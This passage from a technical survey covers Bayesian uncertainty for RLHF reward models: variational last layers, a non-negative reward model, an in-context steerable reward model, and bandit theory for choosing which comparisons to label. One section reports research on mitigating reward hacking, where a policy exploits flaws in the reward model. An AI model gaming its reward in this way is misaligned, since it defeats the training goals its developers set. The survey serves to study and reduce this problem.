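The squared error is that of an ordinary head with weights μ, and the term next to it is the variance of the predicted reward. With the prior N(0, λ⁻¹I), the penalty has a formula too:

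KL = ½ (λ‖μ‖² + λ tr S − log det S) + constant.

The term λ‖μ‖² is ordinary weight decay. The trace grows as q widens, and −log det S grows without limit as the width of q in any direction approaches zero. Without ratings, these two terms would set S to the prior covariance, I/λ. The ratings narrow S along the embeddings they cover, and the optimum is S⁻¹ = λI + (1/s²) Σzᵢzᵢᵀ, the precision matrix A of the exact posterior. For ratings on frozen features, a variational head therefore reaches the closed-form solution, but more slowly.

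The bound is useful because its first term is a sum over examples, so a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient even while the features change. The exact marginal likelihood lacks this property, and maximizing it over flexible features can produce a posterior that is much too narrow. On six small regression datasets, the variational head's log loss was better than that of a head trained on the exact marginal likelihood on three, worse on two, and the same on one.

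Harrison and colleagues average the first term over the n examples and divide the KL penalty by n. This keeps the prior precision at λ regardless of dataset size, which avoids the mismatch in RewardUQ's formulas. Some methods shrink the penalty further, which has the same effect as counting every label several times.

### Full and diagonal covariances

Gradient descent could easily push S to a matrix that is not a valid covariance, so Harrison and colleagues train a lower-triangular matrix P with positive diagonal entries and set S = PPᵀ. The variance zᵀSz is then ‖Pᵀz‖², and log det S is twice the sum of the logs of P's diagonal. The computation per example grows with the square of the layer's width, and no step requires a matrix inversion. With 4,096 features, P has 8.4 million trainable entries. In a test on an image classifier, the variational head made each training step 5.2% slower.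 A Laplace approximation does need an inversion, but only once, and this takes little compute for a reward head, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the variational version.

A diagonal S needs only one variance per weight, but it cannot represent correlations between weights. Suppose one feature measures accuracy and another length, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in all twelve training pairs, so that every δ is (1, 1). With λ = 1 and a curvature of 0.25 per comparison, the posterior precision has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). Under the full covariance, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.53 for another such pair and 1.41 for a pair in which the more accurate answer is shorter, with δ = (1, −1). The second value is the same as under the prior. The best diagonal approximation gives 0.71 for both pairs, so it misses the extra uncertainty that makes the second pair worth labelling.

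### Fitting the head after training or with the features

A developer can fit q in two ways. One is to train the network normally, freeze it, and then maximize the bound over μ and S alone, starting μ at the weights of the trained head. The features then depend only on the ordinary loss, and q has no influence on them. The other is to maximize the bound over μ, S and the feature map together. For ratings, the gradient that reaches an embedding z is then

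[(rating − μᵀz) μ − Sz] / s².

The term with μ is the usual one and corrects the prediction. The new term, −Sz, shrinks the embedding most strongly in the directions where q is widest. Joint training can therefore reduce the predicted variance by making the features vary less along a direction, without providing any more information about it. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that joint training might be expected to make the posterior too narrow when the prior on the features is weak, but report that the randomness of small batches prevented this in practice.

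They compared both procedures with an ordinary network and a last-layer Laplace approximation on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and lower numbers are better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 log loss | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
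|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.941 | 0.107 |
| Variational head, joint training | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.913 | 0.040 |
| Variational head, fitted afterwards | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.831 | 0.063 |
| Laplace head, fitted afterwards | 0.133 | 0.010 | 1.048 | 0.210 |

Both variational procedures beat the ordinary network in every column, but neither beats the other consistently. The Laplace head is the best of the four on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100, so these results don't support a general ranking.

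Their test closest to a reward model used frozen embeddings from the language model OPT-175B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With few training reviews, the variational heads had clearly lower log loss and calibration error than an ordinary network on the same embeddings. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmarked many uncertainty methods on tasks including active learning, where a program picks the examples to label next. On CIFAR-10, a single network with a variational last layer performed nearly as well as ensembles.

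### From ratings to comparisons

The same approach extends to comparisons in a few lines. Let δ be the winner's embedding minus the loser's. Under q, the margin t = θᵀδ is Gaussian with mean m = μᵀδ and variance v = δᵀSδ, and the comparison contributes E[log σ(t)] = −E[log(1 + e^(−t))] to the lower bound. This average has no closed form. But the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of e^(−t) is exp(−m + v/2). Hence

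E[log σ(t)] ≥ −log(1 + exp(−m + v/2)) = log σ(m − v/2).

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry log likelihood with half the margin's variance v subtracted from the margin m. Its gradient with respect to δ is (1 − p̃)(μ − Sδ), where p̃ = σ(m − v/2). This is also the gradient for the winner's embedding, and its negative is the gradient for the loser's.

The posterior in the previous section's worked example has μ = (0.78, 0) and variances 0.28 and 1. For a new comparison with δ = (1, 3), an ordinary head would change δ in proportion to (0.78, 0), increasing the difference in the first feature. The variational head changes it in proportion to (0.50, −3), which mainly shrinks the difference in the second feature, about which the earlier labels contained no information.

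The bound also distorts the width of q. Setting the gradient with respect to S to zero gives

S⁻¹ = λI + Σ(1 − p̃ᵢ) δᵢδᵢᵀ,

whereas the Laplace approximation has the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in place of 1 − p̃ᵢ. For an evenly matched pair with a small variance, the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the model favored the loser by 3, it is 0.95 instead of 0.045, so a surprising label, or a mistaken one, narrows the posterior about 21 times as much as it should.

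In the worked example, maximizing this bound gives the first weight the exact posterior's mean, 0.81, but a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.54. Computing E[log σ(t)] numerically recovers both exact values, so the narrowness comes from Jensen's inequality, not from the Gaussian shape of q. In *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that Gaussian priors on last-layer weights are too restrictive, and use a neural network to generate more flexible ones. That flexibility would add little in this small example.

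Integrating over the margin numerically is an easy remedy here too. Harrison and colleagues' classification bound provides a closed-form alternative. With two classes and one score fixed at 0, it becomes m − log(1 + exp(m + v/2)). This bound is tighter than the other when m is negative and looser when m is positive. Using the larger of the two bounds for each comparison limits the excess weight to a factor of about 2. A developer could also use the variational bound only to train the features, then discard S and compute a Laplace posterior at the end.

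Treating the two responses as separate classes and applying Jensen's inequality before subtracting their scores would give a bound that depends on the variance of each score. For the two cooking responses in the previous section, whose scores are uncertain but whose margin is well known, this bound is about −5.0. Subtracting the embeddings first gives −0.42, close to the true value of −0.41. Maximizing the looser bound would narrow the posterior for the shared cooking feature without any evidence.

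Neither of the two reward models below uses the preference bound.

### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) inserts a random layer between the embedding and the head. ("Reward hacking" is another name for reward overoptimization.) Two small networks turn the embedding into a probability distribution over a vector f of non-negative factors. The reward is r = θᵀf, where the head's weights θ are also random and non-negative. (The paper writes θ for the factors and Φ for the weights.) Since no term in the sum can be negative, the model can lower a score only by reducing helpful factors. After training, the factors fall into recognizable groups, such as refusals of unsafe requests and concise problem-solving.

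Both θ and f have Gamma priors that favor values near zero. Their fitted distributions are Weibull, which cover only positive numbers and are easy to sample. A draw is the scale times (−log u)^(1/shape), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Gradients can pass through this formula, so training estimates the lower bound from random draws and updates the language model, the small networks and the distribution of θ together.

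The distribution over θ is a variational last-layer posterior, because all responses share the same weights and all the labels inform them. A network with fixed weights computes the distribution over f separately for each response. Duan and colleagues call the spread of θ epistemic and the spread of f aleatoric.

The second label is doubtful. Since log σ is concave, a small variance v in the margin lowers the expected log likelihood by about p(1 − p)v/2. The reduction is greatest at p = 0.5, when annotators are evenly split. Other things equal, training therefore makes f less variable for pairs that divide annotators, and their disagreement appears as a mean margin near 0. Duan and colleagues also weaken the penalty that should keep f close to its prior by multiplying it by 10⁻⁵, whereas a true lower bound would give each response's penalty a weight of 1.

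The spread of θ is a more plausible measure of lack of data, although its scale depends on the same multiplier. The main experiments test the reward itself, not whether the spread falls as labels accumulate or rises on unfamiliar text. With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% for an ordinary reward model to 74.2%. On HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 83.6%, while an ensemble reached 72.2%. Gains were smaller for stronger models. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, accuracy on the RewardBench test suite rose from 93.1% to 93.6%.

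Duan and colleagues also tested for length bias on hard pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But the published averages imply that accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the model still preferred the worse response in most pairs.

For best-of-n selection, the paper reports that the ordinary reward model suffers from reward hacking as the KL divergence grows, while the Bayesian one stays aligned with a gold reward. The reinforcement learning results are more mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two Llama policies with PPO and tested each on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the scores in their table give average gains of 7.5 points (from 67.5% to 75.0%) and 0.2 points (from 62.1% to 62.3%). Two reading and trivia benchmarks account for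 nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. For the other policy, four of the five alternative methods have higher averages.

The judgments of response quality are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy on 50% of prompts and the original Llama model on 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained policy on 51% and the original on 31%. These comparisons show that training improved the policy, but they don't show how much an ordinary reward model would have achieved, because the original model had no further reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much of any gain comes from randomness, since the model also adds sparsity and non-negativity, and Duan and colleagues credit sparsity with suppressing misleading correlations.

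### A distribution over a single comparison

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) keep every network weight fixed after training and treat the preference probability itself as random. Their variational in-context reward model (ICRM) reads N example comparisons, called demonstrations, before scoring a response. A user can change the standard of judgment by changing the demonstrations, without retraining the model.

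The head has two outputs for each response, a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair of responses, the probability that the first wins has a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is σ(u − u'), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Its concentration, τ = softplus(s) + softplus(s') + 1, controls how narrow it is, where softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) keeps the terms positive. Training maximizes the expected log probability of the observed winner, minus β/N times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. (The paper writes λ for β.)

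The network learns to output both parameters of the Beta distribution directly, rather than updating them by counting the demonstrations, as the Beta family's conjugacy to win-or-lose labels would allow. The distribution is not a last-layer posterior, because the weights of the two-output head are point estimates and two pairs share no random quantity.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single labelled comparison, the loss is lowest at τ = 2 + N/β. With β = 0.1, this is 12 for one demonstration and 162 for sixteen. The resulting distribution is the same as starting from a uniform prior and observing N/β wins, so each demonstration counts as ten wins, even one that compares recipes when the task is to judge a proof.

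By the same algebra, if a fraction p of annotators prefer the first response, the optimum is Beta(1 + pN/β, 1 + (1 − p)N/β). The mean moves toward p, but the two parameters still add up to 2 + N/β. At the optimum, τ therefore measures neither lack of relevant data nor disagreement in the labels. A trained network may depart from this optimum, but the loss has no term that would make τ fall on unfamiliar text.

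Evidential deep learning is similar in that a network with fixed weights outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. Hofman and colleagues found evidential methods among the worst at detecting images unlike their training data, but they tested image classifiers, so the result is only indirect evidence about ICRM. Hong and colleagues' calibration tests don't resolve this, because they measure how the model's choices respond to the demonstrations, not whether τ is accurate.

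The KL penalty helps on those tests. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels of some demonstrations and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference in the same proportion. With 32 demonstrations from a safety dataset, the average error was 0.10 for ICRM, 0.25 without the KL penalty, and 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same demonstrations. On RM-Bench, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model reached 70.2% with no demonstrations, so the benefit of ICRM is steerability more than default accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that users can also steer it toward harmful answers.

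Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and Hong and colleagues use softplus(s) × u, a heuristic that isn't derived from the Beta distribution. Adding a constant to every utility could reverse the ranking of these scores, even though it doesn't change the preference probabilities. When u is negative, low confidence also raises the score, whereas a pessimistic score would fall. With β = 0.1, a policy trained on this score reached 53.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 51.4% for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for one trained with a program that checks the final answer. With β = 0.5, the policy trained on this score reached 50.2%.

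## Theory: what bandit analyses guarantee when the reward is linear in the features

A developer who is still collecting feedback can use the posterior over the head to choose which prompts and responses to label. Bandit theory gives upper bounds on how much reward a learner loses when it makes such choices while its estimates are still uncertain. The most concrete bounds assume a fixed feature map in which the true reward is exactly linear. Theorists have relaxed this assumption in several ways, but each alternative has its own requirements for the network.

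### Feedback collection as a dueling bandit

In a contextual bandit problem, a program receives a context, chooses an action, and observes a numerical reward for that action only. In the dueling version, it chooses two actions and observes only which one won. For a language model, the prompt x is the context, the responses y and y' are the two actions, and the label for which response won follows the Bradley-Terry model.

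Regret measures what the program loses by not always choosing the best response available, whose reward is r*. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, list two common definitions for a single round:

average regret = r* − (r(x,y) + r(x,y'))/2, weak regret = r* − max(r(x,y), r(x,y')).

If the best candidate has a reward of 3 and the program shows two candidates with rewards of 2 and 1, the average regret is 1.5 and the weak regret is 1. Cumulative regret is the sum of either kind of regret over T rounds. When it grows like √T, the regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so halving the regret per round takes four times as many labels.

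Cumulative regret is a suitable measure for a deployed assistant whose users have to read both responses. Paid annotators lose nothing by reading a bad response, so a developer who hires them cares mainly about the final policy. Das and colleagues therefore bound the suboptimality gap, which is how far the final policy's reward falls below the best possible reward on the prompt where that shortfall is largest.

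### The neural-linear loop

For comparisons, one version of the neural-linear algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Embed several candidate responses to the prompt.
2. Draw two sets of head weights from the posterior.
3. Pair the response that scores highest under one draw with the response that scores highest under the other.
4. Obtain the label and update the posterior over the head.
5. After a fixed number of labels, refit the network and recompute the embeddings.

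Thompson sampling chooses by random draws from the posterior, so it explores mainly where the posterior is still uncertain. In the earlier worked example, the posterior is 0.78 ± 0.53 for the first weight and 0 ± 1 for the second. An option that matches the current favorite except for being one unit lower in the first feature scores higher than the favorite in only 7% of draws. An option that differs only in the second feature scores higher in half of them.

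*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) established the neural-linear method with a benchmark that used numerical rewards. The paper turned datasets such as census records and joke ratings into bandit problems and compared about 50 variants of Thompson sampling and simpler strategies. Its neural-linear algorithm used a network with two layers of 100 units and a separate Bayesian regression for each action. The algorithm added every new reward to the regression immediately but updated the network only at intervals.

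The best neural-linear variant had a mean rank of 17.4, ahead of every other method that used a network. The other two variants, at 22.0 and 22.4, ranked about the same as ensembles and slightly behind the best version of dropout. Networks that always chose the action with the highest predicted reward ranked between 28.7 and 30.7. The best mean rank, 13.9, went to Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, with no network. On the Statlog dataset, which needs a nonlinear model, the neural-linear variants had 0.5% to 1.3% of the regret of random choice, while this linear model had 7.3%. On the joke ratings, the linear model did better, with 62% compared with 71% to 75% for the neural-linear variants. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that exact inference over the last layer is a useful way to get uncertainty from a network, but weaker evidence that learned features are worth having.

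Methods that trained a distribution over all the weights by gradient descent did badly. Riquelme and colleagues suspected that training stopped too early, since a program that must act every round can't train to convergence before each action. They checked this on a linear model, where a formula gives the best diagonal Gaussian. Gradient training improved with more passes over the data but never matched the formula's result. A variational reward head could lag behind its data in the same way, and a test on a fixed dataset would not reveal the lag.

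A bad posterior also affects which data the program collects. If it leads the program to wrongly rule out a good action, the program gathers data about other actions instead. Its posterior may then closely match the exact posterior given those data, even though the regret is already large. Good calibration on the collected comparisons therefore does not prove that the collection went well.

### Stale features and likelihood matching

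Each refit makes the stored precision matrix out of date, and the resulting errors can be large. Suppose a refit swaps the two features in the worked example, so that the twelve pairs that had δ = (1, 0) now have δ = (0, 1). The old matrix gives these pairs a standard deviation of 1, where the correct value is 0.53, and gives 0.53 to pairs that differ only in the feature without data, where the correct value is 1.

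Riquelme and colleagues avoided the problem by embedding the whole dataset again after each refit. This takes a lot of compute with a language model. With 62,000 comparisons and a refit after every 1,000, the network would process about 31 times as many pairs as if it embedded each pair once. When they kept only a limited buffer of recent data instead, performance fell sharply because each refit discarded what the model had learned from older data.

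Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed likelihood matching, which carries the old uncertainty over to the new features using only a small buffer. Written for comparisons, with S for the covariance of the head's weights, the method records the variance of each stored pair's margin before the refit:

sⱼ² = δⱼ,oldᵀ S_old δⱼ,old.

After the refit it embeds the stored pairs again and looks for the valid covariance matrix S_new that minimizes

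Σ (δⱼ,newᵀ S_new δⱼ,new − sⱼ²)².

The weights of the network's retrained output layer become the new mean. *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) replaces the full optimization with a single gradient step per round, followed by a correction that removes any negative variances.

Across eleven datasets, with rewards scaled so that random choice scores 0 and the best method 1, Nabati and colleagues report these averages:

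| Treatment of old data | Average normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Keep everything and recompute all features | 0.914 |
| Keep 100 examples per action, with likelihood matching | 0.917 |
| Keep 100 examples per action, with the outdated matrix uncorrected | 0.832 |
| Keep 100 examples per action and discard the old matrix | 0.588 |

Using an outdated matrix worked much better than using none. The top two rows are harder to compare because the full-memory version refitted its network only every 400 rounds, while the others refitted theirs every round.

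Matching is justified on the grounds that the reward stays the same when the features change. Zahavy and Mannor assume that the expected reward is exactly linear in every feature map the network passes through during training, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Nabati and colleagues allow a small error. With fixed features and numerical rewards, Thompson sampling has regret of at most order d^(3/2)√T. Zahavy and Mannor argue that the proof still holds if the matching is exact, but it generally isn't. Their algorithm also learns the noise variance, which gives the sampled weights heavier tails than the proof allows.

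For a reward head, the matching leaves too much of the covariance undetermined. In the swapped example, the stored pairs determine only the second weight's new variance, which is 0.28. Gradient steps that start from the old matrix leave the first weight's variance at 0.28 too, although it should be 1. A small buffer can't determine the full covariance, which has 1,275 free entries for 50 features and 8.4 million for 4,096. Comparisons cause a further problem if the old network gave both responses in a stored pair the same embedding. The recorded variance is then 0, so matching gives the new head zero variance for a difference that the old network could not represent.

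### Confidence ellipsoids

To turn a posterior into a guarantee, a theorist shows that the true weights θ* probably lie close to the estimate θ̂. The usual region is an ellipsoid:

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ* − θ̂) ≤ β².

In the worked example, the ellipsoid extends 0.53β from the center along the first feature and β along the second. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts it into an interval for any margin:

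|θ*ᵀδ − θ̂ᵀδ| ≤ β √(δᵀH⁻¹δ).

The square root is the margin's posterior standard deviation, so the interval extends β standard deviations on each side of the estimate. Adding this width to the estimate gives an upper confidence bound (UCB), which encourages exploration, while subtracting it gives a cautious estimate for policy training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues use a similar region to train policies cautiously.

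Verma and colleagues use the bound to choose which two responses to compare. Their algorithm first picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then the response with the highest upper bound on its margin over the first. Suppose β = 1 and there are two candidates for the second response. One has an estimated margin of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other has an estimated margin of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Their upper bounds are −0.1 and 0.5, so the algorithm picks the second candidate despite its lower estimated reward.

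The guarantee requires a large β because it must hold for every direction at once. Even if the posterior were exactly Gaussian, a region containing 95% of its mass would need β ≈ 65 with 4,096 features. The radius Das and colleagues prove also grows like √d, and increases with the number of labels and the length of θ*. Practical methods use far narrower intervals, such as RewardUQ's half a standard deviation. They keep the ellipsoid's shape but tune its size, so the theorem no longer applies to them.

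### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues apply this machinery to the choice of what to label. Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), assumes a known, fixed feature map with embeddings of length at most 1, and a true reward θ*ᵀz with ‖θ*‖ ≤ B. In each round it

1. fits θ̂ to the labels so far by maximum likelihood;
2. computes H, the curvature-weighted precision matrix;
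3. searches all prompts and all pairs of responses for the largest δᵀH⁻¹δ;
4. requests a label for that pair.

After T labels, the algorithm averages its T estimates of θ, and the final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest reward under that average. The selection rule chooses pairs only by how uncertain the difference in reward is, regardless of the estimated rewards. It also doesn't down-weight pairs in which one response is strongly favored, although their labels narrow the posterior less.

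With probability at least 1 − p, the suboptimality gap is at most

C B^(3/2) √[(d log(BT/d) + log(T/p)) × log(1 + T/(λκd)) × κd/T],

where C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified and κ is the curvature constant described earlier, which is 22 for reward gaps of up to 3 and larger for wider gaps. For fixed B and apart from logarithms, this is d√(κ/T).

In the proof, the final policy errs on a prompt only if its estimated margin between the best response and the chosen one has the wrong sign, so the loss is no larger than the error in that margin. The ellipsoid limits this error to β standard deviations. Because APO always labels the most uncertain pair, no other pair can have a larger standard deviation than the one it just labelled. Each label also shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction, and there are only d directions, so the variances of the labelled pairs add up to only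 about κd log T. Their average therefore falls like κd/T, up to a log factor.

The bound is too loose to plan a labeling budget for realistic heads. With d = 4,096 and κ = 22, d√(κ/T) drops below 1 only after about 370 million labels. A head with 512 weights needs about 5.8 million. Constants and logarithms would raise both figures. The bound is useful mainly for its rates, since it halves with four times the labels and doubles with twice the features. Its dependence on √κ improves on an earlier bound by Mehta and colleagues, which grows with κ. Das and colleagues believe √κ is unavoidable when the gap is measured in rewards.

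A frozen language model provides the fixed feature map that the theorem requires, but the reward may not be linear in its features. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to ε, the policy can lose up to 2ε in reward on a prompt even with a perfectly fitted head, and more labels will not reduce that loss. Full fine-tuning may reduce ε, but it also changes the features, so the theorem no longer applies.

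#### Where uniform sampling fails

Das and colleagues also prove that labelling prompts at random can fail. Their counterexample has N prompts with two responses each. All but one of the prompts have δ = (1, 0), and the remaining one has δ = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

Suppose N = 10,000, α = 2 log(N − 1) ≈ 18.4, and there are 100 labels. With probability at least 98%, a random sample misses the odd prompt and every label favors the better response. The maximum-likelihood fit, limited to vectors of length α, is then (18.4, 0). This fit ranks the ordinary prompts correctly but predicts a margin of −9.2 for the odd prompt, whose true margin is +9.2.

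The result depends on how loss is measured. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The construction also works only when there are far fewer labels than prompts, and its rewards grow with N. In this example κ is about 100 million, so d√(κ/T) is about 2,000 and APO's bound is too large to be useful.

Following the algorithm by hand shows more convincingly that active selection solves the problem here. After the algorithm labels one ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the more uncertain margin, so the first two labels cover both kinds of prompt. If both labels favor the better response, the maximum-likelihood fit is exactly θ*. The general bound is too coarse to capture this reasoning.

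#### Experiments with simulated labels

The experiments used a batch version of APO with the unweighted matrix V. In one, GPT-2 wrote continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive response in each of 5,000 pairs as the winner. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate on held-out pairs than one trained on a random 40%. After training with PPO, the policy based on the 10% of pairs chosen by APO beat the one based on the random 40% in 60% of comparisons.

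The other experiment used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model providing the labels instead of human annotators. Of 8,000 training pairs, 4,500 had a reward gap below 1 and 1,000 had a gap above 3. Das and colleagues chose this mix to make careful selection important. When each method had 2,000 labels, APO's policy again won 60% of comparisons.

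These are large reductions in the number of labels needed, especially in the first experiment. But the classifier or reward model that generated the preferences was also used to score the final policies, and the main comparisons were only against random selection. The results provide little evidence about performance with noisy human labels or with a pool in which most pairs are already informative.

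### What happens when the features can change

*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a neural-linear loop that learns its features. Its algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound, computed from the last layer alone, and retrains the network at intervals. It never updates the old embeddings in its precision matrix. For numerical rewards, the paper proves that regret still grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

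The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights. In an extremely wide network, training moves each weight so little that the kernel stays nearly constant and old embeddings remain approximately valid. Nabati and colleagues tested this on networks 50 to 1,024 units wide. The kernel changed less in the wider networks but still changed for a significant part of training.

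A fine-tuned language model fits the assumption poorly for another reason. Neural-LinUCB restarts every retraining from the same random weights, but a reward model starts from pretrained weights, and developers fine-tune it so that its features adapt to preferences. Small LoRA updates might leave the embeddings nearly unchanged. A developer can check this by comparing embeddings of the same few hundred pairs before and after a refit.

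Verma and colleagues extend the wide-network approach to comparisons. Their uncertainty covers all the weights, using the network's gradients at its random starting point as features, and they don't assume that the reward is linear in the last layer's features. Their confidence bound applies to reward differences, as it should for comparisons, and regret grows roughly as κD√T. The effective dimension D is a log-determinant that measures how many distinct directions the gradient differences span. Regret is sublinear only if D grows more slowly than √T.

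The theorem requires a very wide network. One error term in the confidence bound is proportional to t^(4/3)/m^(1/6), ignoring a logarithmic factor, for t comparisons and a network of width m. To keep this term from growing, m must increase at least as fast as t^8, so doubling the number of comparisons requires a network 256 times as wide. No language model is close to that wide, and the theorem assumes a fully connected network, not a transformer. The covariance over all weights would also be impractical, which is the problem that motivated Bayesian last layers.

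*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses no features. The learner draws a function from a posterior over a class of functions, each of which estimates the reward still to come after every step. It then compares two complete sequences of steps. Regret grows like √T, multiplied by factors for the length of the sequences and the complexity of the class. One factor, the Bellman eluder dimension, roughly counts how many experiences in a row can each be unpredictable from the ones before.

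The class must contain the true function, which is plausible for a large network. It must also be complete, meaning that computing a step's value from any member's estimates for the next step gives another function in the class. This is hard to verify for text generated token by token. If the whole response counts as a single action, completeness only requires the class to contain the true reward. Even then, a √T rate is informative only if the complexity factors are small, and no theorem here bounds them for a transformer. Drawing exactly from a posterior over billions of weights is also infeasible. Feng and Fu note that efficient algorithms are hard to design in this setting.

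Das and colleagues also give a version of APO for general function classes. For a linear reward, its bound becomes κd/√T, which is worse than their main result by a factor of √κ.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the features fixed and known but drops the assumption that each response has a reward. The probability that y beats y' is σ(zᵀMz'), where z and z' are the embeddings of y and y', and M is an unknown matrix with Mᵀ = −M. If one feature is constant, the ordinary linear reward is a special case. The model can also represent cyclic preferences. For example, if the embeddings of three responses form an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, each at distance 1 from it, and M has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), then each response beats the next with a probability of 85%, which no set of scores can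 reproduce.

When preferences form cycles, there may be no best response, so Lee and colleagues measure regret against a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. They also add a penalty to the objective, such as a KL penalty, to keep policies from becoming too extreme. The regret bound then depends on the squares of the estimation errors, and regret grows only like (log T)². However, the bound also contains a factor of d⁴, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 4,096 features.

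The proof also requires a policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of zzᵀ must be positive, and the bound worsens as that eigenvalue shrinks. A language model's embeddings violate this condition if even one coordinate is a linear combination of the others. Projecting them onto the directions in which they vary most would restore it, but might remove a rare feature that annotators care about. Fine-tuning would also violate the requirement that the features stay fixed.

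## How learning the features as a point estimate limits the posterior

The regret bounds for a linear reward assume fixed, known features. In practice, a network learns the features from data, and a Bayesian last layer then treats them as certain.

### The variance that the head omits

Write ω for all the weights below the head. Many values of ω may fit the training data about equally well, and each gives its own embeddings and its own posterior over θ. The law of total variance, which Depeweg and colleagues used in 2018 to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) recounts, also splits the epistemic uncertainty about a reward:

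Var(r) = E_ω[Var(r | ω)] + Var_ω(E[r | ω]).

The first term is the average variance when the features are known, and the second is the variance that comes from not knowing them. A Bayesian last layer roughly estimates the first term by computing Var(r | ω) at one fitted value of ω, and it sets the second to zero. An ensemble of separately trained networks captures some of the second term because its members have different features.

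Suppose the first feature of the earlier worked example records whether a response cites a source, and the response with the citation won nine of the twelve comparisons. All the cited sources were real. Feature map A assigns 1 to any citation, while feature map B assigns 1 to a real citation and −1 to an invented one. Both maps produce identical embeddings for the training data, so they fit the labels equally well.

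A new response cites an article that doesn't exist, and its rival cites nothing. The margin between them is 0.78 ± 0.53 under map A and −0.78 ± 0.53 under map B. If the maps are equally plausible, the first variance term (within maps) is 0.28, the second (between maps) is 0.61, and the margin is 0 ± 0.94. A last layer built on map A gives 0.78 ± 0.53. With another 12,000 comparisons of the same kind and the same win rate, it would give 1.10 ± 0.02, although the correct standard deviation, accounting for both maps, would be about 1.10.

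The head does even worse if the rival is the same response with a real citation. Map A gives both the same embedding, so δ = 0 and the margin's standard deviation is 0 for any prior and however few the labels. A labelling rule that picks the pair with the largest δᵀH⁻¹δ, such as the one in Active Preference Optimization, would rank this pair last. Labelling it would not change θ, because a label moves the fit by a multiple of its pair's δ. Only further training of the feature map could separate the two responses.

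Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, add a tangent-kernel correction for the missing term and prove that it never lowers the variance. The limit also appears outside Gaussian posteriors, for example with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which dropout in the last layer alone gave only part of the benefit of using it throughout the network.

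### Features that discard too much

Map A is a mild case of feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates feature collapse with two clusters of points in a plane. A network trained to tell the clusters apart mapped the whole plane onto a line. One point far from both clusters landed among the features of the training data, so no output layer could distinguish it from familiar inputs.

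They also tested image classifiers with a Gaussian process as the output layer. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and had to give higher uncertainty to photographs of house numbers. One method classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its uncertainty scored only 0.498 at separating the two kinds of image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a feature map designed to preserve distances, the score rose to 0.959. The two versions used different network architectures, so the distance constraint may not explain the whole difference.

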